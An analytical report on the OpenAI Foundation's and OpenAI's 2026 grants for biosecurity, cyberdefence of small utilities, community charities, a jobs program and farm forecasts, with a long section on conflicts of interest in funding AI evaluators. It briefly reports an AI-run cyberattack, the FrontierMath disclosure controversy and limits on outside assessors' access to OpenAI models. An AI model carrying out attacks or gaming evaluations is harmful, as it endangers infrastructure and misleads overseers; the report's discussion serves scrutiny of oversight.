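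The company has also supported biosecurity, mostly with access to its models. In August 2026 it gave a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit working on nuclear and biological dangers, to study how experts can share information about AI-related biological risks across borders. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that this was one of 14 projects sharing $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers selected developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, for work such as early detection and screening.

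The company is also contributing to a British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The UK government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). None of this support comes from the Foundation.

### Cybersecurity for those who can't afford it

SecureBio treats cybersecurity as a preview of what AI may do in biology. In 2025 Anthropic reported what it believed was the first large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. AI can also help defenders, but Zaremba expects large companies to pay for that themselves. The Foundation therefore plans to focus on organizations with less money, which will struggle to adopt AI defenses quickly enough.

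American water systems are one example of weak cybersecurity. The country has about 150,000 public water systems, and more than 97% of them serve 10,000 people or fewer. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70% of the systems it had recently inspected violated basic security requirements. Some still had default passwords on their equipment.

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, noted in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Newer models are better still. Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security told Cybersecurity Dive that scanning for weaknesses and automating attacks "used to take real skill and time".

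Attackers and defenders can use similar tools, but an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to fix nearly all of them. A large software company can repair its code and send the update to millions of customers overnight. A small water utility may have to wait for the manufacturer of a 20-year-old controller to release an update, then test it without interrupting the water supply. If AI found 500 flaws in the utility's systems and its staff could fix five a week, the repairs would take almost two years, and an attacker with the same AI could use the remaining flaws in the meantime.

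Cash can therefore pay for things that AI tools can't provide. A security specialist who cost $150,000 a year and looked after 20 small utilities would cost $7,500 per utility. At that rate, $10 million would cover more than 1,300 utilities for a year. The specialist could start by changing default passwords, which people can find without an advanced model.

Repairing shared open-source software is another efficient use of money, because one fix can protect everyone who installs it. OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security group, lists OpenAI (the company, not the Foundation) among seven funders that together gave $12.5 million for this in March. The money was partly meant to help volunteers cope with a flood of AI-generated reports of flaws.

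The clearest sign of the Foundation's own direction is its job advertisement for a *Program Director, Formal Methods*, who would lead work on mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified. Testing checks a program in some situations, while a proof can rule out whole classes of error in every situation its assumptions cover.

The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 9,000 lines of code. Its developers needed roughly 20 person-years to prove it correct. AI could greatly reduce the labor such proofs require, which might eventually let small organizations get safer software without hiring anyone. But a proof does not help if the specification is wrong or an employee gives away a password, and utilities will keep using their old equipment for years. Formal verification would be a good long-term investment for the Foundation, but the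 utilities at risk now also need other help.

### The company's separate $1 billion

On 3 September 2026 the company promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships through a program called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI, 2026). The program starts in the United States and gives priority to water systems, electric grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the people who maintain open-source software.

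Daybreak has two levels. Blue uses the company's ordinary models for common defensive work, and Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks. A user can have a model review old code, judge which flaws are most dangerous and test repairs. After attacks on American water systems, the company had already offered up to $1 million in credits and help. It said teams used this to develop and confirm fixes while water service continued.

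Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as "credit against OpenAI's own products". OpenAI can provide such credit for less than its stated value. For example, if running its models cost 40 cents for every dollar it normally charges, $1 billion in free use would cost it $400 million.

"Subsidized" may not mean free, either. A week after the announcement, OpenAI said that every verified government body could have Daybreak Blue at half the standard price. If the whole $1 billion went toward half-price discounts, users would have to pay OpenAI another $1 billion to receive it. OpenAI also accepts applications for access credits, which might cover the full price, so the share of the price that users would pay is unknown. According to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, submitting the form does not guarantee funding or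 access.

| | The Foundation's pledge | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The nonprofit | The company |
| Form | Mainly grants, plus the Foundation's own programs | Mainly subsidized use of OpenAI's models, with training and support |
| Purpose | Medicine, jobs, AI resilience and communities | Cybersecurity for essential services |
| Planned period | One year, to late March 2027 | Six months, to early March 2027 |
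| What a recipient can buy | Whatever the grant agreement allows, including staff and equipment | Nothing, because the recipient gets services |

Because the two periods end within weeks of each other, people may add the two $1 billion sums together or mistake one for the other. The sums also serve different interests. Daybreak could win the company long-term customers, while the Foundation does not need its grantees to use OpenAI's products. Its fund for local nonprofits lets grantees choose any AI tool or none.

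Daybreak also clearly has reputational value for OpenAI. As The Straits Times pointed out in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company announced Daybreak on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, when it was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack. The help can still be useful, because small utilities could not build such models and OpenAI does not give everyone access to the strongest ones.

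The bigger doubt is whether the intended users can absorb so much help, since using $1 billion in six months would mean using about $5.5 million worth a day. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that many organizations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. OpenAI is addressing part of this through a six-month pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies. The pilot will train an initial group of defenders, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

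### How to tell whether a defense works

A year without an engineered pandemic would be almost no evidence that SecureBio's system works, because most years would pass without one even if the system didn't exist, so a donor needs to test the system directly.

Someone could test an early-warning system by secretly adding a harmless marked sequence to a few samples and timing how long the laboratory takes to report it. The system would need many such tests, because even if it caught the sequence 30 times out of 30, it could still be missing up to about 10% of them. SecureBio plans to have its own staff and outside consultants look for ways to get past its system, and to check that it does not miss whole classes of virus.

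The rate of false alarms also matters. At 80 samples a week, the laboratory would examine about 4,200 a year. One false alarm per 1,000 samples would mean about four a year, which health officials could investigate. At one per 100, there would be about 42 a year, and officials would probably start to ignore them.

The share of DNA orders that companies screen is a useful measure but can mislead. Raising it from 80% to 95% would do little to stop an attacker who could still find a seller that doesn't screen. Regular decoy orders, like the ones MIT sent, would show how many companies catch a dangerous request. For protective equipment, a city could hold a drill and count how many essential workers have a well-fitting respirator within two days.

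The time from discovering a flaw to installing the repair is a better measure of a cybersecurity grant's results than the number of flaws found, which can rise while a utility's backlog of repairs grows. The time taken by the slowest tenth of repairs is especially useful, because attackers can use any flaw that remains unrepaired.

The Foundation or the company could also measure whether its help prevents break-ins. If 200 utilities applied and it could help only 100 at first, it could choose those 100 by lottery. Six months later, authorized testers who did not know which utilities had received help would try to break into all 200. If they broke into 60 of the 100 still waiting and 40 of the 100 that had received help, the difference would be too large to dismiss as luck.

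## Grants for workers, communities and charities

The OpenAI Foundation's grants to local charities are much smaller than its medical grants, and they grew out of advice that OpenAI sought before the recapitalization. In April 2025 OpenAI convened a commission on its nonprofit's philanthropy, run by Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors. The members were the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the political and financial adviser Jack Oliver, and Robert Ross, known for leading The California Endowment, a health foundation.

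### What the Nonprofit Commission advised

In its July report, the Commission to Advise OpenAI’s Nonprofit (2025) said it had consulted more than 500 people and 100 organizations over three months, including unions, schools, churches and health groups. It made ten recommendations. Several are too general to check, such as adopting a "people-first" charter, but the report also contains specific proposals:

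- set up a fast emergency fund for community groups that had lost other funding;
- give trusted local organizations money for several years at a time;
- let communities help decide where grants go, and publish how their advice changed decisions;
- track grants on a public dashboard and report mistakes every year;
- try out an "AI dividend", for example in a tribal or rural area where automation has displaced workers.

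The Commission did not rank these proposals or say how much money each should get, so OpenAI could adopt the easy ones and still say it had listened. Many of the groups the report quotes are in California, and all the consultation seems to have taken place in the United States. This is a narrow group to consult for a nonprofit whose mission concerns all of humanity, as the Commission partly acknowledged.

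The report also mentions that OpenAI staff were already working with a health system on hepatitis C care. A year later, the Foundation granted the Common Health Coalition $100 million for work on hepatitis C.

OpenAI's board thanked the Commission for its work. The same month, OpenAI promised $50 million to nonprofits, and in September 2025 it opened applications to the People-First AI Fund.

### The People-First AI Fund

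Nearly 3,000 organizations applied for grants, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In December 2025, 208 of them, or about 7%, received a total of $40.5 million. The Foundation gave out the remaining $9.5 million of the initial $50 million in spring 2026 and listed six recipients, most of them in health. It then committed another $50 million, which it awarded to 163 nonprofits in October.

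| Round | Total | Recipients | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 | About $195,000 |
| Spring 2026 | $9.5 million | 6 | About $1.6 million |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 | About $307,000 |

The average grant was 58% larger in October than in December because the Foundation had about a quarter more money and chose about a fifth fewer recipients. But a typical small charity may not have received 58% more. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* opened the 2026 round to some organizations that pass money on to others. One grantee, the Colorado News Collaborative, connects 200 local news organizations. A few large grants to such organizations would raise the average without changing what most recipients got.

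The grants in the December and October rounds are unrestricted, so charities can spend them on anything that serves their mission, including rent, salaries or a new boiler. Charities must spend most other grants on one stated purpose, such as building a chatbot for tenants.

The main argument for unrestricted grants is that a charity usually knows its own needs better than a distant funder does. With an unrestricted grant, a legal aid office that finds its AI tool makes mistakes can hire a lawyer to check the answers, rather than having to finish the tool to fulfill a contract. The Commission added that charities waste effort copying a funder's language and metrics to win approval. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed recipients of MacKenzie Scott's unrestricted gifts, and most reported stronger finances. However, Scott's gifts are typically in the millions, and recipients have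 a reason to speak well of a donor.

However, the Foundation will find it hard to tell what its money achieved. A museum could spend its whole grant on heating, which may be the right choice for the museum but wouldn't teach anyone anything about AI. The Foundation could still learn by comparing charities that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, much as the Welsh vaccine study compared people born on either side of a cutoff date. With thousands of applicants, it should have enough close cases to compare.

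A one-time grant also limits what a charity can do. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, the average October grant would pay three people for one year. The OpenAI Foundation says most of the October grantees are new to the fund, so most of the 208 charities from the first round did not win again. Choosing new grantees spreads the money more widely but goes against the Commission's advice to support organizations for several years.

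The grantees' plans vary widely. JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools to help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction, a plan that closely matches an example in the Commission's report. A tenant who gets the wrong court date from one of these tools could lose their home, so it is reassuring that legal aid groups are helping to shape them.

The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina helps rural schools claim public money for students' mental health care. It says it helped partner schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and triple the number of students receiving care, partly by using AI for paperwork. Those results came before the October grant, but they suggest a good use for the money, because a grant that helps schools claim more public funds can bring in far more than it costs.

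Dollar For, one of the spring grantees, helps patients apply for hospitals' financial assistance. It has cleared more than $150 million in medical debt for over 47,000 people, or about $3,200 each, and hopes AI will help it reach $1 billion. Its results will be easier to judge than most, because it can count the bills that hospitals forgive.

### The jobs program

In March, Taylor promised details of the Foundation's work on jobs within weeks. In late May, *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Divya Siddarth and Zaremba, announced an initial commitment of $250 million. Zaremba called the program Jobs and Economic Futures. Siddarth had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can help govern AI.

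The first of the program's three parts is measurement. Economists often study which tasks AI could do, but a job combines many tasks, and a company that automates some of them may dismiss the worker or give them other work. Siddarth and Zaremba also want to know who gains when AI makes a business more productive: its workers, owners, customers or the government. They plan to fund better employment statistics around the world, including in poorer countries.

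Another part would help people through the disruption. Siddarth and Zaremba mention easier access to unemployment benefits, help with job searches and wage-loss insurance, and they admit that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed. Wage-loss insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a worker went from $60,000 a year to $45,000 and the insurance covered half the loss, it would pay $7,500 a year. Economists who studied an American program for older workers displaced by trade found that it got people back to work sooner, so wage-loss insurance is a good candidate for a larger trial.

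The last part concerns a future in which wages make up a much smaller share of income. Siddarth and Zaremba propose research and pilots on taxing capital more and labor less, and on public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska. They also suggest tax rules that adjust automatically. For example, a government could set a tax on exceptionally high profits at zero today and raise it by one percentage point for every point that wages' share of national income fell. People who disagree about AI's effects could agree on such a rule in advance, though companies would have a strong reason to lobby against it once it began to cost them money.

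Siddarth and Zaremba named no partners or grantees. They expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year".

### What became of it

The Foundation does not appear to have announced any grants from this program by early December, and it mentioned the program less often in public as the year went on. In June Zaremba still treated it as separate from AI Resilience, but by August the Foundation was advertising for someone to run an "Econ Lab" under AI Resilience, and the advertisement cited the $250 million. At about the same time, the Foundation left jobs out of the list of areas in its general call for applicants.

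In early November, none of the ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's news page was about jobs. By 25 November the Foundation no longer listed an economics position among its open roles. It may have filled the position or dropped it.

The most likely explanation is that the Foundation moved the work into AI Resilience, but it does not seem to have said so. Such a move might also let it count the $250 million toward its $25 billion commitment, which covers AI resilience but not jobs as such.

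The move may also have changed what the money is for. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab* describes a small team that would bring together economists who take AGI seriously, build simulated economies and develop new theories, because "the standard toolkit likely won't cut it" if AI can do most work. This research is useful and few others fund it, but it mostly serves the long-term part of the May plan. The advertisement includes little about helping people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

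Other funders have moved faster to help workers. In June two former governors, Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit that will test ways to retrain workers and help them change jobs, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It plans to judge itself by whether people get good jobs and keep them. Constantin's *RAISE US* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft as the nonprofit's funders and gives its size as both $500 million and $1 billion. "OpenAI" there probably means the company, so the listing is not good evidence of a first grant from the Foundation.

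In October the Rockefeller Foundation launched a coalition that aims to raise $1 billion and help 500,000 Americans find good jobs. Its partners had already committed more than $800 million, according to EconoTimes' *Rockefeller Coalition Seeks $1 Billion to Help Americans Find Jobs*.

### Is $250 million enough to matter?

The evidence on how many jobs AI has eliminated is mixed. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Two months later, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption to the US labor market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. AI has improved greatly since then, so neither result reliably predicts conditions in 2027.

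In March Altman warned of a "massive and fast change to the economy". But by the May announcement he had joined those who think predictions of a "jobs apocalypse" are overblown, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*. The two views don't necessarily conflict, since an economy can change quickly without mass unemployment. Siddarth and Zaremba's position is easier to defend because they argue for preparing under deep uncertainty and don't rely on either forecast.

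$250 million is a tiny amount of direct help for workers. The Rockefeller coalition's targets work out at $2,000 per person. At that price, the OpenAI Foundation could help 125,000 people, roughly as many as American employers lay off or dismiss in two or three days. If AI put a million people out of work, the money would come to $250 each. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), the United States already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on higher education, job training and unemployment insurance. The $250 million is at most about a tenth of one percent of that.

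It is a large sum for research, though. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the main US figures on jobs and wages, has a budget of roughly $700 million a year. A trial that gave 2,000 workers the wage-loss insurance described above for two years would cost about $30 million. If the insurance worked, governments could fund it on a scale that no charity can match. The Foundation's best chance of helping workers is therefore to find out what works before governments need to know. That makes the lack of announced grants more worrying than the size of the commitment, because a two-year trial that starts in 2027 cannot produce results before 2029.

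### Makanju's civil society program

Makanju's program, AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, has been much quicker to name recipients. It aims to use AI in essential services, help charities adopt it responsibly, and build tools that many organizations can share. The OpenAI Foundation argues that groups providing local services have historically been among the last to benefit from new technology. After the hepatitis C grant, the program announced three more projects in the autumn.

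**Weather forecasts for farmers.** The Foundation is paying $60 million to six organizations that aim to bring forecasts to 100 million small farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa within three years. A farmer who plants after the first heavy rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. Traditional forecasting needs supercomputers that many poorer countries cannot afford, while AI models can match or beat it with far less computing. Researchers can also train these models to predict what farmers need to know, such as when sustained rains will start.

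According to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, the University of Chicago and UC Berkeley will help national weather agencies make the forecasts, and the crop research center CIMMYT will predict wheat diseases. Two nonprofits, Precision Development and Digital Green, will turn the forecasts into advice and deliver it by phone. AIM for Scale, which receives its money through the University of Notre Dame, will look for lasting funding from governments and development banks.

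The plan costs 60 cents per farmer, so it could be very good value. In randomized trials, farmers have changed their decisions when they got accurate forecasts, and the Innovation Commission, based at the University of Chicago, estimates the benefit at up to $141 per farmer. If one farmer in 235 gained that much, the gains would cover the $60 million. But $141 is the top of the range, and governments will pay some of the delivery costs.

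The estimate also comes from people close to the project. The economist Michael Kremer, whom the Foundation quotes in support of it, works at the University of Chicago and sits on Precision Development's board, as the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) discloses. Kremer won a Nobel prize for using experiments to fight poverty, and the trials are published, so these ties are a reason to want independent evaluation more than to doubt the idea.

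Reaching 100 million people is ambitious but not absurd, because India sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 2025. But a text message would count as reaching someone even if nobody read it. A better test would compare farmers who receive forecasts with similar farmers who don't, to see whether they plant at different times and earn more.

**AI by voice.** In the second half of September the Foundation announced the project "Broadening the benefits of AI, starting with voice". The project's budget does not seem to have been widely reported. That month, 60 companies, governments and charities set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language and voice, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The timing suggests a connection, but it is unclear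 whether the OpenAI Foundation is one of the 60.

People who cannot read need voice tools because they get little from a chatbot they have to type to. Developers usually train speech systems on many hours of recordings with matching text, but few such recordings exist for many languages. Better voice tools would also help the farming project, because some of the farmers it is meant to reach cannot read a forecast.

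**Public services in cities.** In October the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million program for nonprofits that work with city governments. Grants will range from $500,000 to $2 million. Applications closed on 29 November. The Rockefeller Foundation had already supported similar projects, including flood alerts in Rio de Janeiro and forecasts of dengue outbreaks in Cali, Colombia, and it plans to give some of them more money.

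The two foundations describe the $50 million as a joint sum, and the split does not appear to be public. If they split it equally, the OpenAI Foundation would give $25 million. Counting the full $50 million as its gift would probably overstate its contribution.

| Project | Amount | Who pays | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, both years | $100 million | OpenAI Foundation | 377 grants to US nonprofits |
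| Jobs and Economic Futures | $250 million committed | OpenAI Foundation | None named |
| Hepatitis C | $100 million | OpenAI Foundation | Common Health Coalition |
| Farm forecasts | $60 million | OpenAI Foundation, with governments and development banks to take over later | Six organizations |
| AI by voice | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cities Deliver | $50 million | OpenAI and Rockefeller foundations, split unclear | Not yet chosen |

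### What unions and community groups want

Many of the people the Commission consulted wanted power over decisions as well as money. Participants in a Southern California listening session concluded that OpenAI should help communities "meaningfully govern" how it distributes its resources. People in rural northern California asked whether some of the money made from personal data could go back to those who supplied it. Brandon Nicholson of the Hidden Genius Project, which teaches technology to young Black men, rejected a merely advisory role: "If we say, we hope they listen, then we've already lost." The Commission also reported that some communities doubted its own process.

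Unions have also asked for a say over AI at work. The American Federation of Teachers, which helps OpenAI and others shape AI training for schools, insists that teachers have a say in how companies build the tools. Taylor said in March that the Foundation had begun talking to unions about jobs, but it does not appear to have published what the unions said.

The Foundation has met some of these demands. It gives unrestricted money, names the grantees of its community fund and says that feedback from communities shaped the fund's 2026 priorities. With the jobs program, it invited the public to describe how AI was affecting their work. Makanju has promised "shared decision-making" with local organizations. But there is no public sign that any community group has a vote on grants, or that the Foundation has built the dashboard the Commission wanted. The Commission also hoped for an independent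 report card on OpenAI and its rivals after a year, but as far as is publicly known, none had appeared when the year ended in July 2026.

Justin Steele, who directed nearly $700 million in giving at Google's charitable arm, raises a more basic objection in *OpenAI Just Became America's Biggest Foundation. Now What?* He suggests asking OpenAI what it will "refuse to build because it can't be made right through subsequent charity". Steele now runs a company that sells AI tools for finding grants, and he includes himself in the criticism. The people who could answer his question are the Foundation's directors, who approve the grants and also have power over what the company releases. The question does not make the grants to tenants' groups or farmers less useful.

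## Keeping grants independent of OpenAI's interests

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and some of its grantees will test, criticize or use OpenAI's products. The Foundation's stake is worth about $200 billion, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value costs it about $2 billion, twice its pledge. A grantee that found a serious fault in ChatGPT could cause a fall of that size. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Bonta and Jennings acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest when they accepted the restructuring. Some philanthropic leaders argue that the Foundation's early grants did little to resolve those concerns.

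The conflict of interest is small for many grants. OpenAI doesn't sell an Alzheimer's drug, so it has little to lose if an experiment at the Arc Institute fails. The grants that need protection are mostly those about AI.

### Customers, critics and unasked questions

One worry is that grants will enlarge the market for AI. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, a People-First AI Fund grantee in California, is piloting AI tools to handle requests for help and produce material in several languages. The organization might choose OpenAI's software out of gratitude, or choose AI when another receptionist would serve its clients better.

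The OpenAI Foundation deals with the first problem by calling the fund "product-agnostic" and letting grantees use any tool or none. This does less to solve the second problem, because the Foundation's spring round was for organizations "using AI to drive impact", and a charity that had tried AI and dropped it would probably not have qualified.

If each of the 377 grants led to purchases of $15,000 a year from OpenAI, the company would gain about $5.7 million a year in direct sales, or roughly 0.01% of its revenue. Projects that bring AI to people who have never used it, such as the one on voice tools, could matter more to the company in the long run.

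Grantees may also soften their criticism of OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in *Our funding* that it aims to inform the public with "trustworthy data and evidence about AI". OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained its model on the problems, but the late disclosure made the score harder to trust.

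An evaluator can also depend on a company without being paid by it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for the nonprofit's six-week check of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

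Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the full findings. These protections are useful, but Transluce hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Huo that none of the four outside groups could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

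The third worry is that researchers will avoid questions with awkward answers. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17. The company, not the Foundation, funds this program, which is separate from the company's smaller ones on young people and mental health. A panel of "internal experts and advisors" chooses the projects. The panel may prefer studies of ChatGPT, and one criterion is how well a project complements OpenAI's research agenda. Researchers don't have to publish their results.

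The same rules sensibly favor projects whose findings people could trust, whether or not those findings please AI companies. Studying ChatGPT also makes sense, since so many teenagers use it. But a researcher who wanted to test whether teenagers would be better off without chatbots might reasonably expect little support. The Foundation's plan is a little broader, because Zaremba wants research to help families decide "if and how" to use AI. The Foundation has not published rules for how it will choose that research or release the results.

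### What sponsors do to research

The best evidence on how funders affect research comes from medicine, where companies have paid for many studies. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The company-funded ones were 27% more likely to find that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 company-funded ones would.

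This doesn't prove that the money caused the difference, since companies may mainly test their most promising products. The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on one. Any bias therefore probably comes from choices those checks miss, such as testing a drug against a weak rival or leaving a bad result unpublished.

The gap can be much wider when researchers interpret evidence instead of producing it. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other 75. The industry may have sought out people who already agreed with it, which would be a problem even if no author changed their mind.

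Sponsors also affect which questions researchers ask. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of this influence in medicine, food and other fields, and found that companies tended to favor research on products they could sell. A food company might fund research on added vitamins rather than on whether people should eat less of its product.

Evidence on AI is thinner. In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science professors at four leading universities and found that large technology companies had funded more than half of those whose funding they could trace. This finding doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's results. In a 2026 study of social media research, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half the papers in top journals had ties to the industry, mostly undisclosed, and that those papers focused less on the effects of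 features that shape a whole platform. This is probably the most relevant evidence for research on chatbots and teenagers.

None of these studies covers funding from a nonprofit that controls a company with a stake in the results. The drug companies in Lundh's review often designed the trials and employed some of the authors, while the Foundation mostly pays other people to do their own work. The Foundation must also put its mission ahead of profit. If it took this duty seriously, it would want to hear about a dangerous model as early as possible.

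But the Foundation is more exposed to conflicts of interest than a drug company in two ways. A drug company usually has other products if one fails, while nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board. The medical evidence seems a fair guide to grants for testing AI models or studying chatbots, but a poor one to grants for cancer vaccines or hepatitis C.

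### Safeguards and what they cost

**Outside reviewers** can tell a funder when it is avoiding a good but unwelcome proposal. Trefethen thanked "external scientific reviewers" for helping to inform the Foundation's first Alzheimer's strategies, but he didn't name them or say that they had judged individual grants. Outside review takes time, and in a field as small as AI safety the best reviewers may be the applicants' friends or rivals. Reviewers would be most useful if they ranked proposals and the Foundation had to explain publicly when it overruled them.

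**Long, unrestricted grants** give a funder fewer chances to show displeasure. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to establish, says in *Transparency and Governance* that it treats its main corporate funding as general support so that donors can't use it to steer the work. An evaluator with a one-year grant always has to ask for more money soon, while one that receives five years' money at the start can publish four annual reports before renewal becomes pressing. At $5 million a year, a five-year grant would cost $25 million, or 2.5% of the pledge. However, the Foundation couldn't easily get its money back if the evaluator did poor work.

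**Freedom to publish** needs one exception. If a tester finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, the developer needs time to fix it before the result is published. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI has asked for this time in its principles for outside assessors. But a delay with no fixed end could keep a finding from ever being published. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* sets a better rule for the group's consulting work on AI safety. FAR.AI may withhold a result to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing an unrepaired flaw, but not to protect a company from competitive harm. The rule has already cost FAR.AI money, since it says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

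**Pooled funds run by others** separate the donor from the choice of grantee. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million after OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The company said its money would not influence which projects the institute chose, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. A pooled fund is probably the best arrangement for grants to people who test OpenAI's models, but the donor gives up control, and the fund is only as independent as whoever runs it. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund financed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropies. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. When Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, took over.

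**Conflict rules** should cover directors as well as staff. According to Inside Philanthropy, Altman has no shares in OpenAI but has invested in some 400 other companies. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, says that he and another Foundation director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares in the chip company Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. This matters because the Foundation plans to give some grantees computing power. If a grant would send business to a supplier, any director with shares in that supplier should take no part in the decision.

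Staff who own no OpenAI shares would have one less reason to fear a finding that hurts the company. Someone with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a report cut the share price by 1%. Zaremba, Makanju and Arnold all came from OpenAI, and the Foundation does not appear to have said whether they still own any shares. A strict ban on owning them would make it harder to hire people who know OpenAI well. The Foundation could instead require staff to sell their shares over a year or two, or bar shareholders from working on grants to people who test the company's models.

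| Safeguard | Main cost | What the Foundation has done |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Delay, and few experts without ties | Used them for its Alzheimer's strategy, without naming them |
| Unrestricted grants | Results are harder to measure | Adopted for the two large community rounds |
| Multi-year grants | Hard to stop funding poor work | No general policy found |
| Freedom to publish | Some flaws need repair first | No general policy found |
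| Pooled funds run by others | Loss of control | None found for AI safety; the gift to the Alignment Project came from the company |
| Published conflict rules | Awkward disclosures, and directors who must step aside | None found for grants |
| Staff with no shares | Harder to hire from OpenAI | No rule found |

The conflict of interest is strongest in grants for model safety and young people, and the Foundation has disclosed the least about those. It has done the most to protect independence in its grants to local charities, where the conflict is mildest. It may have good rules that it hasn't published, but people reading a grantee's work can't take those into account. Publishing a standard grant agreement would cost almost nothing and would show whether grantees may criticize OpenAI and whether the Foundation can see their results early.

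### Should anyone refuse the money?

Some groups already have rules about whose money they accept, written mostly with companies in mind. The policy institute IAPS takes no money from for-profit organizations, or from anyone it believes might compromise its independence. Because the Foundation is a nonprofit, IAPS would have to judge whether its money might do that. FAR.AI limits income from AI developers and charities "acting on behalf of" them to 10% of its revenue. If that limit covered the Foundation, a group with $18 million from other sources could accept at most $2 million from it.

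METR, which tests AI agents, has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations directed by employees of leading AI companies. Altman is a Foundation director, so a grant from the Foundation might fall under that rule. METR has found other donors, including The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, which shows that an evaluator can do without this money. But it still uses a lot of free access to the companies' models. Its founder, Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it also has to compete directly with the companies for staff.

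Most organizations won't find it so easy. Few donors can give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, biosecurity and research on chatbots, and studies can't be done without funding. OpenAI also argues, reasonably, that independent researchers can explore ideas AI companies might miss, even though the companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models.

A boycott can also backfire by leaving a fund to choose among the researchers who worry least about independence. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new foundation that would fund research on ending smoking. The deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not take its money. They had good reasons, given the tobacco industry's record. The OpenAI Foundation has a much better claim to be a real charity, and its medical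 grantees have little reason to refuse.

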